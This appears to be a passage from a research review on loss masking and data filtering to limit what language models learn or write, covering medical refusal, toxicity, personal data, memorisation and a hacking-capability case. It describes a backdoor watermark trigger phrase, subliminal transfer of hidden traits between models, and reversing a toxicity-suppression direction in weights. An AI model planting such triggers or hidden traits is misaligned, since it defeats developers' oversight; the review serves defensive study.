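| Token removal | refused twice as often as the untreated model | no notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | refused slightly less often than the untreated model | no refusals |
| Document filtering | refused only slightly more often than ordinary requests | refused often |

Removal made refusal easier to teach, but masking made little difference. When the researchers trained the models to emit a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence, removal again worked best and masking performed the same as no treatment.

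Their explanation is that the removal model only has to distinguish words it has been trained on from words it hasn't. This would also explain the result with masking. The word "botulism" has appeared in its proper contexts in a masked model's input as often as in an untreated model's, so it doesn't stand out as unfamiliar.

A cue like that works only for coarse distinctions. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal states of their 61-million-parameter models to tell texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. The classifiers did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered one. Token filtering would therefore be a poor choice for a developer who wanted a model to discuss neurology but refuse to discuss infectious disease.

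For distinctions this fine, knowing the subject seems to help. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained models on hazardous biology with a marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions with the marker and refuse the same questions without it. A 14-billion-parameter model refused 97 of 166 virology questions from a general exam after ordinary refusal training, but only 33 after training with the marker method. The marker-trained model still refused most hazardous questions.

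To test whether knowledge was the cause, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked training data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This doesn't contradict the result for removal, because that task was to separate medicine from everything else, while this one was to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology. The marker method depends on the developer keeping the weights private, since the model retains the knowledge. Unlike removal, loss masking doesn't make medical words unfamiliar, and unlike the marker method, it doesn't train the model on the answers it should refuse to give.

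### When the labels are wrong

Any classifier makes mistakes, and Rathi and Radford measured the cost of extra ones by flipping some of its labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ and each label is flipped with probability $r$, the share of wrong labels becomes

$$e = 1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

The first product is the share of labels that were right and weren't flipped, and the second is the share that were wrong and that a flip corrected. They took $a$ to be 0.89, so 11% of labels were wrong before any flipping. Flipping 5% of the labels raises this to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

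In models of up to 521 million parameters, the slowdown fell steeply as the error rate first rose, then levelled off. This fits the copying result, where a mask that left two thirds of the repeated pairs in the loss had no visible effect. In a corpus with a billion medical tokens, flipping 5% of the labels would return about 50 million of those tokens to the loss, and a model can learn a lot from that many.

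Flipping labels at random is in one way an easy test, because real classifiers make their mistakes in clusters. A classifier might miss most of the text on some rare disease, for instance, and a model could then learn that topic almost as if there were no mask. The average loss over all medical text would barely change.

Rathi and Radford propose lowering the threshold to mask much more text, including a lot that isn't medical, and then training a larger model. They tested this with loss masking. A low threshold catches nearly all the medical tokens but only some of the others, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. In their runs, heavier masking moved the models closer to the goal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere as they grew. It also made them worse at everything for a given amount of compute, so a developer needs a bigger training run to make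 up for a bad classifier.

Glarou and Jaggi made the same tradeoff when they filtered documents. At the threshold with the best F1 score, their document classifier would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They lowered the threshold until only 1% remained, but at that threshold more than half of the documents they removed weren't medical.

The classifier's training labels can be fairly crude. Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents, then gave every token the label of the sentence or document it was in. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at filtering, though the gap widened with scale. In another test, a token classifier built on a strong model learned from the labels of a much weaker one and outperformed it, but this didn't work for document classifiers. These results are encouraging for subjects without a ready-made set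 of latents. But even a perfect classifier of medical text would miss sentences that teach medicine without mentioning it.

Starting loss masking late also lets the model learn from medical text, since it trains on that text until masking begins. Rathi and Radford tested this with models of up to 521 million parameters. Delaying masking until 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective. A developer therefore can't save money by masking only the last part of pretraining, and a model that has already gone through ordinary pretraining is a poor starting point.

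### Larger models

The largest model in these experiments has 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Up to that size, filtering got more effective as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues mention a second 2026 study that found the same trend in language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the classifier misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool while answering. They are optimistic about low thresholds because large models need little text to learn a subject, but for the same reason, these models could also learn from the small amount of medical text that the classifier misses.

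An experiment with the programming language Rust gives some idea of how quickly a bigger model can fill a gap. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that trained for 15,000 steps on data without Rust and then continued on the full corpus. The paper reports that half of the model's deficit in predicting Rust terms disappeared after 9.4 million tokens. A model trained on unfiltered data had needed 450 million tokens from the start of training to reach the same accuracy.

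Before Rust was reintroduced, 17.6% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 44.7% of the unfiltered model's. After 500 million more tokens, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. Other programming languages presumably supplied much of what the model needed. Biology is fairly close to medicine, though perhaps not as close as those languages are to Rust, and Rathi and Radford specifically aimed to leave it unmasked.

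## Masking names, personal data and harmful text

Keeping particular words out of a model's output is easier than keeping the model ignorant of medicine. A company may not mind if its model understands an insult or reads a customer's phone number, as long as the model never writes either. The model's ability to read masked words is useful here, and Wang, Finlayson and colleagues built a method that relies on it.

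### Understanding without generating

Wang and colleagues call their method SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier labels every token as high-risk ($l_i = 1$) or low-risk ($l_i = 0$), and the loss on a document is

$$L = -\sum_{i:\,l_i=0} \log p_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,l_i=1} f_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$, so low-risk tokens get the ordinary loss. For high-risk tokens there are two versions of $f_i$:

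- Masked SLUNG sets $f_i = 0$, which is plain loss masking.
- Unlikelihood SLUNG sets $f_i = \log(1 - p_i)$, which penalises the model for expecting the high-risk token.

The table gives the loss on one high-risk token under each rule.

| Probability the model gave the token | Ordinary loss | Masked | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 0.01 |

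Wang and colleagues first tried this on toxic language. They used OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of its training, about 4 billion tokens, but replaced about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that the filter would have rejected. Based on a classifier's score for each sentence, 34 million of the new tokens were definitely toxic, 81 million possibly toxic and 97 million harmless.

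The masked version left both the definitely and the possibly toxic tokens out of the loss. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the rest, because penalising the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse. Classifier errors do less harm under masking. When the classifier flags a harmless sentence by mistake, masking gives the model less practice, while a penalty teaches it to avoid harmless words.

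The researchers measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with an automatic toxicity rater. They measured recognition by training a linear classifier on the model's internal states to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than the original OLMo and a model trained normally on all the Reddit text. Their output was only slightly more toxic than the original model's, while the normally trained model's was much more toxic. Another model trained on only the harmless Reddit sentences got no better at recognition, so the improvement came from including the toxic ones in training.

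The pattern held after instruction tuning. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million tokens of toxic Reddit text, recognition kept improving as the amount of toxic text grew, and toxic output rose much less with masking than with normal training.

The output test was fairly weak because the models always wrote their most likely next token, so a toxic word could become much more probable without ever appearing in the output. Some of the original OLMo's knowledge of toxic language may also have come from unmasked text, since the model had gone through almost all of its pretraining before the experiment began and no filter catches everything.

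None of the models got worse at predicting ordinary web text. On harmless Reddit text, perplexity was 17.14 with masking, 17.19 for the model trained only on the harmless sentences, and 17.91 with the unlikelihood penalty. The penalty evidently made the model slightly worse at predicting the whole style of writing in which the toxic words appeared.

### Authors the model can describe but doesn't name

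In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They trained on the answers alone and treated the authors' names as the high-risk tokens. They then asked the model the questions, counted how often a reply contained any of these authors' first or last names, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the facts were right.

| Training | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
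|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model had never come across these authors. Its 57.5% came from copying names out of the questions. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, a model can easily begin its reply with "Roshni Rahman". The masked model began with "She" and correctly said that she writes chick lit.

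Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a name is enough to discourage it. That can't be the whole explanation, because if training had left the model's tendency to copy names unchanged, it would still have copied them more than half the time. The names probably became steadily less likely because they were never the right answer, while openings such as "She" and "Critics" became more likely.

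Because the questions contained the names, the experiment mainly tests whether the model repeats a name, rather than whether it remembers one. To test memory, researchers could describe an author and ask the model to pick the name from a list. The copying result is also a drawback for users, who often want a reply to mention the person they asked about.

For capability control, these results suggest that masking can keep a model from producing the masked content without keeping it from learning about that content. The masked model's gain in fully correct answers was about 70% of the ordinarily trained model's. Most of the facts in those answers were in unmasked words, so the model could be expected to learn them, but it also learned to connect them to names it had never been trained to write. In the toxicity experiment, the masked words were themselves the subject, and the model got better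 at understanding them. A model trained this way on text about pathogens might rarely name a pathogen but still know a good deal about it.

Wang and colleagues left it to future work to test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. They argue that a proper test requires training a model from scratch, because otherwise a developer can't be sure that it never trained on unmasked high-risk text.

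### Personal information

With personal data, a developer mostly wants the model not to reproduce the string. Kosireddy and Lucas tested masking on the email signature of an invented person, Blizzard T. Husky. They added the 59-token signature, which included an address and phone number, to the end of 100 messages from the Enron email collection. Then they fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on the collection, with and without the signature masked, and drew 100 samples from each model.

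A second experiment used a backdoor watermark, a secret phrase that makes a model write a recognisable notice so that its owner can prove where the model came from. The researchers inserted the phrase "milk represent particular" into 100 emails and added a notice at the end of each. They masked the phrase but not the notice.

| Prompt | Output counted | Ordinary, 3 passes | Masked, 3 passes | Ordinary, 1 pass | Masked, 1 pass |
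|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off and name | Whole signature | 100% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| A blank space | Whole signature | 47% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| A blank space | Secret phrase | 6% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Secret phrase | Notice | 75% | 89% | 14% | 33% |

The signature test gave no hits in 100 samples, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The last row repeats, on a small scale, the finding that a masked model still learns from what it reads. The model never wrote the secret phrase unprompted, but it responded to the phrase at least as reliably as the ordinary model did. Kosireddy and Lucas suspect that the higher rate with masking may be an accident of their settings, though it appeared after both one pass and three.

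The researchers counted only word-for-word copies of the whole signature, so a model that gave the right phone number with the wrong postcode would have passed. They also knew exactly where the signature was. In a real archive, the same phone number might appear in the body of another email with different punctuation and be left unmasked.

A more sensitive test ranks the secret against others of its kind. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, used four-digit codes and measured what researchers call exposure:

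$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all 10,000 possible codes, and $r$ is the true code's rank when they are sorted from most to least probable under the model. A code ranked first has an exposure of 13.29 and a code ranked hundredth has 6.64. The average is about 1.4 if the model has learned nothing about the code. Exposure suits loss masking well because it compares the true code with other codes. If masking makes the model less likely to write digits in general, the wrong codes become less probable too, and the ranking still shows how probable the true code is relative to them.

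Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to rewrite emails, masking the user's message as usual and training on the reply. Every reply ended with a code that belonged to the sender. In some runs the user's message also contained the code, and in others the code was blacked out. The models barely memorised codes they could read. They could copy a code from the message, but even after many repetitions they couldn't recall it once it was removed. When the code was blacked out, the models had to produce it from the sender's details, and they sometimes memorised it after a few repetitions.

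So whether a secret appears in masked text seems to matter less than whether the model must know it to predict unmasked text. An arbitrary number in a masked message does little to help predict later words unless they repeat it, and then the model can copy it. The gradients that flow back through masked tokens therefore do little to store the number in the weights. Medical terms are different because they help to predict much of what follows. The finding also suggests that a developer who deletes personal data from the prompts but overlooks it in the replies could make memorisation worse.

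In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leaked names that appeared only in the inputs of fine-tuning examples. Part of their data came from German hospital discharge letters. They prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and about 46 afterwards, averaged over five runs, but the number of different names among them fell from 15 to 14. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, correct completions fell from 83 to 48.

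These counts are weak evidence that input-only leakage is the serious risk Szep and colleagues consider it to be, because a model can often guess a common name from its first letter. Szep and colleagues also don't specify whether the inputs counted toward the loss, so any real increase may have come from training directly on the names.

Kosireddy and Lucas inserted only one signature, so their results may not carry over to an archive where thousands of unmasked secrets surround the masked ones. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model codes that each appeared twice, exposure stayed at chance level. When they mixed in other codes that appeared up to 64 times, the codes seen only twice became detectable.

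Masking identifying words also works with models that learn by filling in blanks. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) puts these words on a blacklist, leaves them in the text, and never trains the model to predict them. They still help the model predict the words around them, and the paper reports little risk that the model will reproduce them.

### Goldfish loss and verbatim recitation

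Long passages are easier to protect than short secrets, since a single wrong token spoils a recital. The goldfish loss that Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024 masks one token in every $k$ on average, whatever the text is about. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each token a probability of 0.999. It will then recite 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens were masked and the model has to guess those with a probability of 0.95 each, its chance of a perfect recital is

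$$0.999^{171} \times 0.95^{85} \approx 0.01$$

The mask must cover the same tokens every time a passage appears in training. If the tokens were chosen at random each time, the model would eventually train on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore apply a hash function to the 13 tokens before each position and mask the position if the result falls below $1/k$. The function always gives the same result for the same 13 tokens, so the masking decision is the same wherever the passage appears.

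After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could recite 84 of them with ordinary training and none with a quarter of the tokens masked. In a more realistic training run with the same share masked, 81% of the model's attempts to recite training text first went wrong at a masked token. Masking at this rate means a developer has to feed in about 26.7 billion tokens to get 20 billion that count toward the loss.

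The model had still learned what the articles said. On a scale that rates similarity in meaning, its continuations scored 75%, compared with 97% for ordinary training and 5% for a model that had never seen the articles. In the realistic run, one attack designed to work out which texts had been in the training data identified 88.5% of them while wrongly flagging only one unseen text in a thousand. This is mostly a success for Hans and colleagues, who wanted the model to keep the knowledge, but someone trying to withhold it would have failed, and a recitation test can't detect that failure.

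*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later applied the method to larger models trained on books from Project Gutenberg, with only 2% of tokens masked. After 128 repetitions of the text, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect copy. The goldfish models scored below 0.4 and did about as well as ordinary models on general benchmarks.

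*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports similar success in further training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, with half the tokens masked. Recitation rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because it had already memorised some of the masked tokens during pretraining on Wikipedia.

Near-duplicates are the main weakness, as Hans and colleagues warned. If a second copy of an article differs by one word, the hash changes at every position that depends on that word. Each of those positions then gets a new draw and is masked with probability $1/k$. If a quarter of tokens are masked, three-quarters of the tokens that were masked in that stretch of the first copy would count toward the loss in the second. With a lower masking rate, that share would be larger.

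*Apertus*, which describes the released models trained with goldfish loss, reports the same fragility. The developers masked about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or 2%, and used the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to mask each one. A one-token difference between two copies of a text can therefore change the mask for the next 50 positions, and nearly all the tokens that had been masked there would then count toward the loss. Web pages often exist in many slightly different versions, so famous texts are the hardest to protect this way.

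The Apertus developers filtered personal data and toxic text out of the training data instead of relying on goldfish loss. They replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and in nine languages they dropped the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

### Choosing tokens by their effect

A classifier for toxic words finds text that looks toxic, which may not be the text that teaches a model to be toxic. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to find the latter with influence functions, a way of estimating how a model's behaviour would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. Their score for token $j$ of document $i$ is

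$$S_{ij} \approx -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_{ij})$$

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on that token, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The two $\bar g$ terms are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and harmless sample texts. A high score means training on the token would make toxic text more likely relative to harmless text. Subtracting the harmless gradient keeps words like "the" from scoring high just because they help the model write any text.

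From the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, Coalson and colleagues selected at most 2% of the corpus. They then penalised these tokens instead of masking them:

$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j})$$

$T_i$ is the set of selected tokens in document $i$, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. They chose a penalty because dropping the most influential half of the training examples had reduced toxicity by only a third and made the model much less fluent. But that experiment removed whole examples and used a cruder score, so masking the selected tokens might still have worked.

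The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family in several ways and had it continue each test prompt 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 59% of prompts after ordinary training, 36% after training on data without the toxic documents, and 6.5% with the penalty. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, which they attributed to their small training set.

The form of the penalty may also contribute. The unlikelihood loss lowers a token's logit with a gradient of size $p$, the token's probability, so the penalty weakens as the token becomes less likely. In IF-Guide the gradient has size $1-p$, which is largest for tokens that are already unlikely. Penalties of that kind can also lower the probability of other words, which is called the squeezing effect.

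Coalson and colleagues argue that their models never learn toxic representations, and toxic tokens that the ordinary model would have predicted stay improbable in every layer. But another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They computed the average difference between the model's final-layer states on toxic and harmless prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it as the model wrote. Toxicity rose to the maximum. Unless the rater was reacting to garbled text, the model could still write toxic language and was suppressing it with something close to a single adjustment, which anyone with access to the weights could reverse. Adversarial prompts still worked on a smaller IF-Guide model 22% of the time, about half the rate for an ordinary one.

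A related method, TOSS, is meant to keep fine-tuning from weakening a chat model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the largest shifts towards unsafe behaviour came in the first few tokens of a reply, where a willing opening replaces "I cannot". Masking the first five tokens of every training response made the model only slightly safer and considerably less useful, because those tokens also teach it how to begin an answer to the new task. The fixed mask also missed some harmful tokens later in the responses.

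TOSS instead trains two reference models, one on harmful responses and one on good examples of the task, and scores each token by

$$S(y) = \log P_{\text{harmful}}(y) - \log P_{\text{useful}}(y)$$

A token scores 3.9 if the harmful model assigns it a probability of 0.5 and the useful model assigns it 0.01, and it scores 0 if both assign it the same probability. The developer masks the tokens with the highest scores and fine-tunes on the rest. Li and colleagues report that this produced safer and more useful models than discarding whole examples.

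Selecting tokens by their effect might help with skills such as deception, for which nobody can write a list of words to mask. The developer would still need examples of the unwanted behaviour and, for TOSS, a model trained to show it. Coalson and colleagues found that a 160-million-parameter model could select tokens for a billion-parameter model almost as well as the larger model could, which reduces the computation needed. That may not work for a skill that only large models have, because a small model's gradients would provide little information about which tokens teach it.

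## Skills acquired from text that was not masked

Even if a mask covered every medical sentence in a corpus, a model could still learn some medicine from the remaining text. It might learn from fragments too short for a classifier to detect, or infer an unstated fact from evidence spread over many documents. It might also pick up tendencies from text that another model wrote, or build the withheld skill from abilities that the developer wants it to have. Most of the evidence comes from models whose training data lacked certain material, not from models trained with a mask, so it applies to masking only indirectly.

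### Fragments in other text

GPT-2, an English-language model from 2019, is an early example of a model learning a skill from fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recount that its English training documents occasionally contained a few words of French, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". These fragments were enough for GPT-2 to show some basic French when researchers prompted it suitably.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* that a large English corpus can contain hundreds of millions of foreign tokens even if less than 1% of it is in other languages, which is within the error rate of a strong language classifier. A model's performance in a language correlated strongly with how much of that language it had seen. The amount of overlooked text also grows with the corpus. If such text makes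 up one token in ten thousand, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like the one for the Apertus models, contains 1.5 billion overlooked tokens.

Both findings are about missing data, and the foreign text that remained in these corpora counted towards the loss like any other text. A token-level mask could cover a French phrase inside an English page, but the model might still learn to read some French without learning to write it, because an English translation often follows a foreign quotation.

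A language is probably easier to learn from fragments than most subjects are, because the same common words and constructions keep recurring, while scattered mentions of unrelated facts don't reinforce one another.

### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints left in other documents. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the hints appear in the training data but not in the prompt.

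In their clearest experiment, the researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about how far, and in what direction, it lay from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise so that the model couldn't match a distance it had memorised.

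No single statement identifies the city. The points 16,900 km from Sydney form a large circle that passes close to both London and Paris. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance determines which of the two is correct.

When the researchers then asked what city the label stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time on average. The models could also use this inference to choose a typical food from the right country over foods from neighbouring countries, giving the right food an average probability of 57%. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, without letting it reason in writing, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably stored the city's identity during training, rather than working it out from recalled distances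 when asked.

One plausible explanation is that GPT-3.5 already had a representation of Paris from which it could estimate distances. Making the new label's representation resemble that of Paris would lower the loss on thousands of statements at once, and would also connect the label to everything else the model knew about Paris. Treutlein and colleagues left the mechanism to future work.

Although the experiment wasn't designed to test loss masking, its loss covered only the assistant's replies, which gave the distances. The label "City 50337" was in the user's question, so training never rewarded the model for predicting it. The model learned what the label meant only because that helped it predict the distances. This is a small, direct demonstration that a model can learn the meaning of masked words from unmasked ones.

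Token removal would probably have blocked this inference. If the same placeholder had replaced all five cities' labels, the model would have had no way to tell which distances belonged to the same city. Another task gives some idea of what happens without labels. The models saw pairs of inputs and outputs from two functions, such as $x - 1$ and $3x$, without names to tell them apart. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it did poorly at picking the right set of functions from a list, though still better than the baseline. The missing names may not be the only reason for the poor result, since the task also differed in other ways.

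Each hint can be very weak. In a third task, models predicted the flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' direct answers about the bias weren't very accurate, but from the probabilities behind those answers, the researchers could tell which of the two coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Nothing in a single flip would lead a classifier that judges one passage at a time to flag it.

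The city experiment is also easier than the case a developer would worry about, because GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris and lacked only the link between Paris and its label. A model with medicine masked from the start would lack much of the background needed for such an inference. In real training data, the relevant hints are also scattered among billions of irrelevant documents, whereas every document in the experiment was a hint.

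Inference of this kind was unreliable in 2024. Models could define simple functions from examples of their outputs, even $x + 883$, but struggled with some slightly more complex ones. When they had to compose two functions learned separately, they beat the baseline by only 6%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on. On three of those tasks, GPT-4 was no better at predicting the kind of data it had trained on, so it was apparently better at the inference itself. The two models may differ in architecture and fine-tuning method as well as size, so this is weak evidence about scale.

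Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage inferences complex enough to matter for safety. Their comparison gives reason not to extend that judgement to the much stronger models of 2026. Later work has also shown that models can draw a wider range of inferences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a finding that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour, though no training example describes it. The paper itself studies how models use facts from earlier in training to interpret later examples. A developer who masked worked examples of a dangerous procedure but left general descriptions of it unmasked would be relying on the model not to connect the two.

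### Text written by another model

Developers often train models on text written by other models, and that text can carry a tendency that a human reader wouldn't find in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Then they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. Asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats with the same enthusiasm as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

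The teacher and the student had to start from the same model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change $\delta$ to its weights. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number sequences respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, with a squared-error loss, its weights change by

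$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights never move against the teacher's change $\delta$, and usually move partly along it, whatever the training text is about. If $\delta$ was a small gradient step on examples of the trait, the student's step lowers the loss on those examples or leaves it the same. When the student starts from different weights, the two models' outputs no longer differ by $J\delta$, so the argument fails. The argument also applies only loosely to a teacher whose trait comes from an instruction, because it requires the instruction to act like a small change in the weights.

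For a masked model, the risk would come from synthetic training data. A developer might have an unmasked model write programming exercises, delete anything medical, and train the masked model on the rest. As far as anyone knows, this is a problem only if the two models share a starting point, which is rare when the masked model was pretrained from scratch.

This is again evidence about missing data, since the number sequences contained no references to cats, and it is the weakest evidence here that a model could acquire a withheld skill. A student model can already say that it likes cats, and the training only makes it more likely to do so. Learning to diagnose an illness from number sequences would require a new ability. The 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. If that is right, the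 effect should matter little in ordinary pretraining, which adjusts all the weights. The calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA, but it gives only the direction of the student's step, so the effect could still be negligible in practice.

### Hacking skill without hacking data

A developer can leave cyberattacks out of the training data but will usually still want the model to be good at programming. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the main training on text.

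Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

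It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
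| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The score rose by 57.2 points over Kimi K3 with the security data and by 47.7 points, or 83% as much, without it. The effect of removing the data is clearer in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The model still solved about four out of five of these tasks, though, so it could clearly hack.

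Independent tests also found the model capable. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was at the frontier of closed models in June 2026. Neither model got through the institute's hardest network.

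*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability, a more modest goal than preventing hacking. A small reduction in ability can be enough to meet that goal. On Moonshot's own test, the reduction put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, while the version with security data would have scored above it.

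General programming practice could explain much of the remaining skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do with odd inputs, write small programs, run them and work out why they failed. Suppose an exploit takes ten such steps in a row and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. These invented figures show how steeply the chance of complete success rises:

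| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 90% to 98% on ordinary programming steps would more than double its success at exploits without seeing a single new one. (The resemblance to Moonshot's scores is deliberate and isn't evidence that the model works like this.)

Moonshot's result fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Kimi K3 already solved a third of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro may have inherited much of the specialist knowledge it needed. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so the model would have kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. Starting that late would make the removal less effective, as delaying the mask did for medicine. The filter may also have missed some security data. To show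 that a model can learn the skill from general programming alone, Moonshot would have to keep security material out from the first step of pretraining onward.

The K3.1 Pro experiment removed text from the training data instead of masking its loss. Masking the same text probably wouldn't have reduced the skill any more than removal did, because the model would still have received the text as input.

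### What a model can and cannot rebuild

Knowledge a model has pieced together may still be of limited use to an attacker. If a plan depended on five facts and the model inferred each with 56% reliability, as in the city experiment, all five would be right only about 5% of the time. The attacker might not know which ones were wrong. A model that has to derive a method each time also uses more computation and has more chances to make a mistake than one that has memorized it.

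Loss masking gives less protection when the model's answers are easy to check. In programming, someone can usually just try again after a wrong guess, because the program either works or doesn't. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may waste weeks and be hard to trace. The model may also need to derive a correct answer only once, because an attacker can save it and supply it in later prompts.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test of whether a model can rebuild something it lacks. The model would be made to forget the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a string of characters in a longer text, along with explanations and code templates that would reveal it. It would then have to derive an efficient method from first principles. A time limit can distinguish a rediscovery from a slower substitute. In the worst case, searching a million-character text for a thousand-character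 string takes about a billion comparisons with the obvious method and about two million with Knuth–Morris–Pratt.

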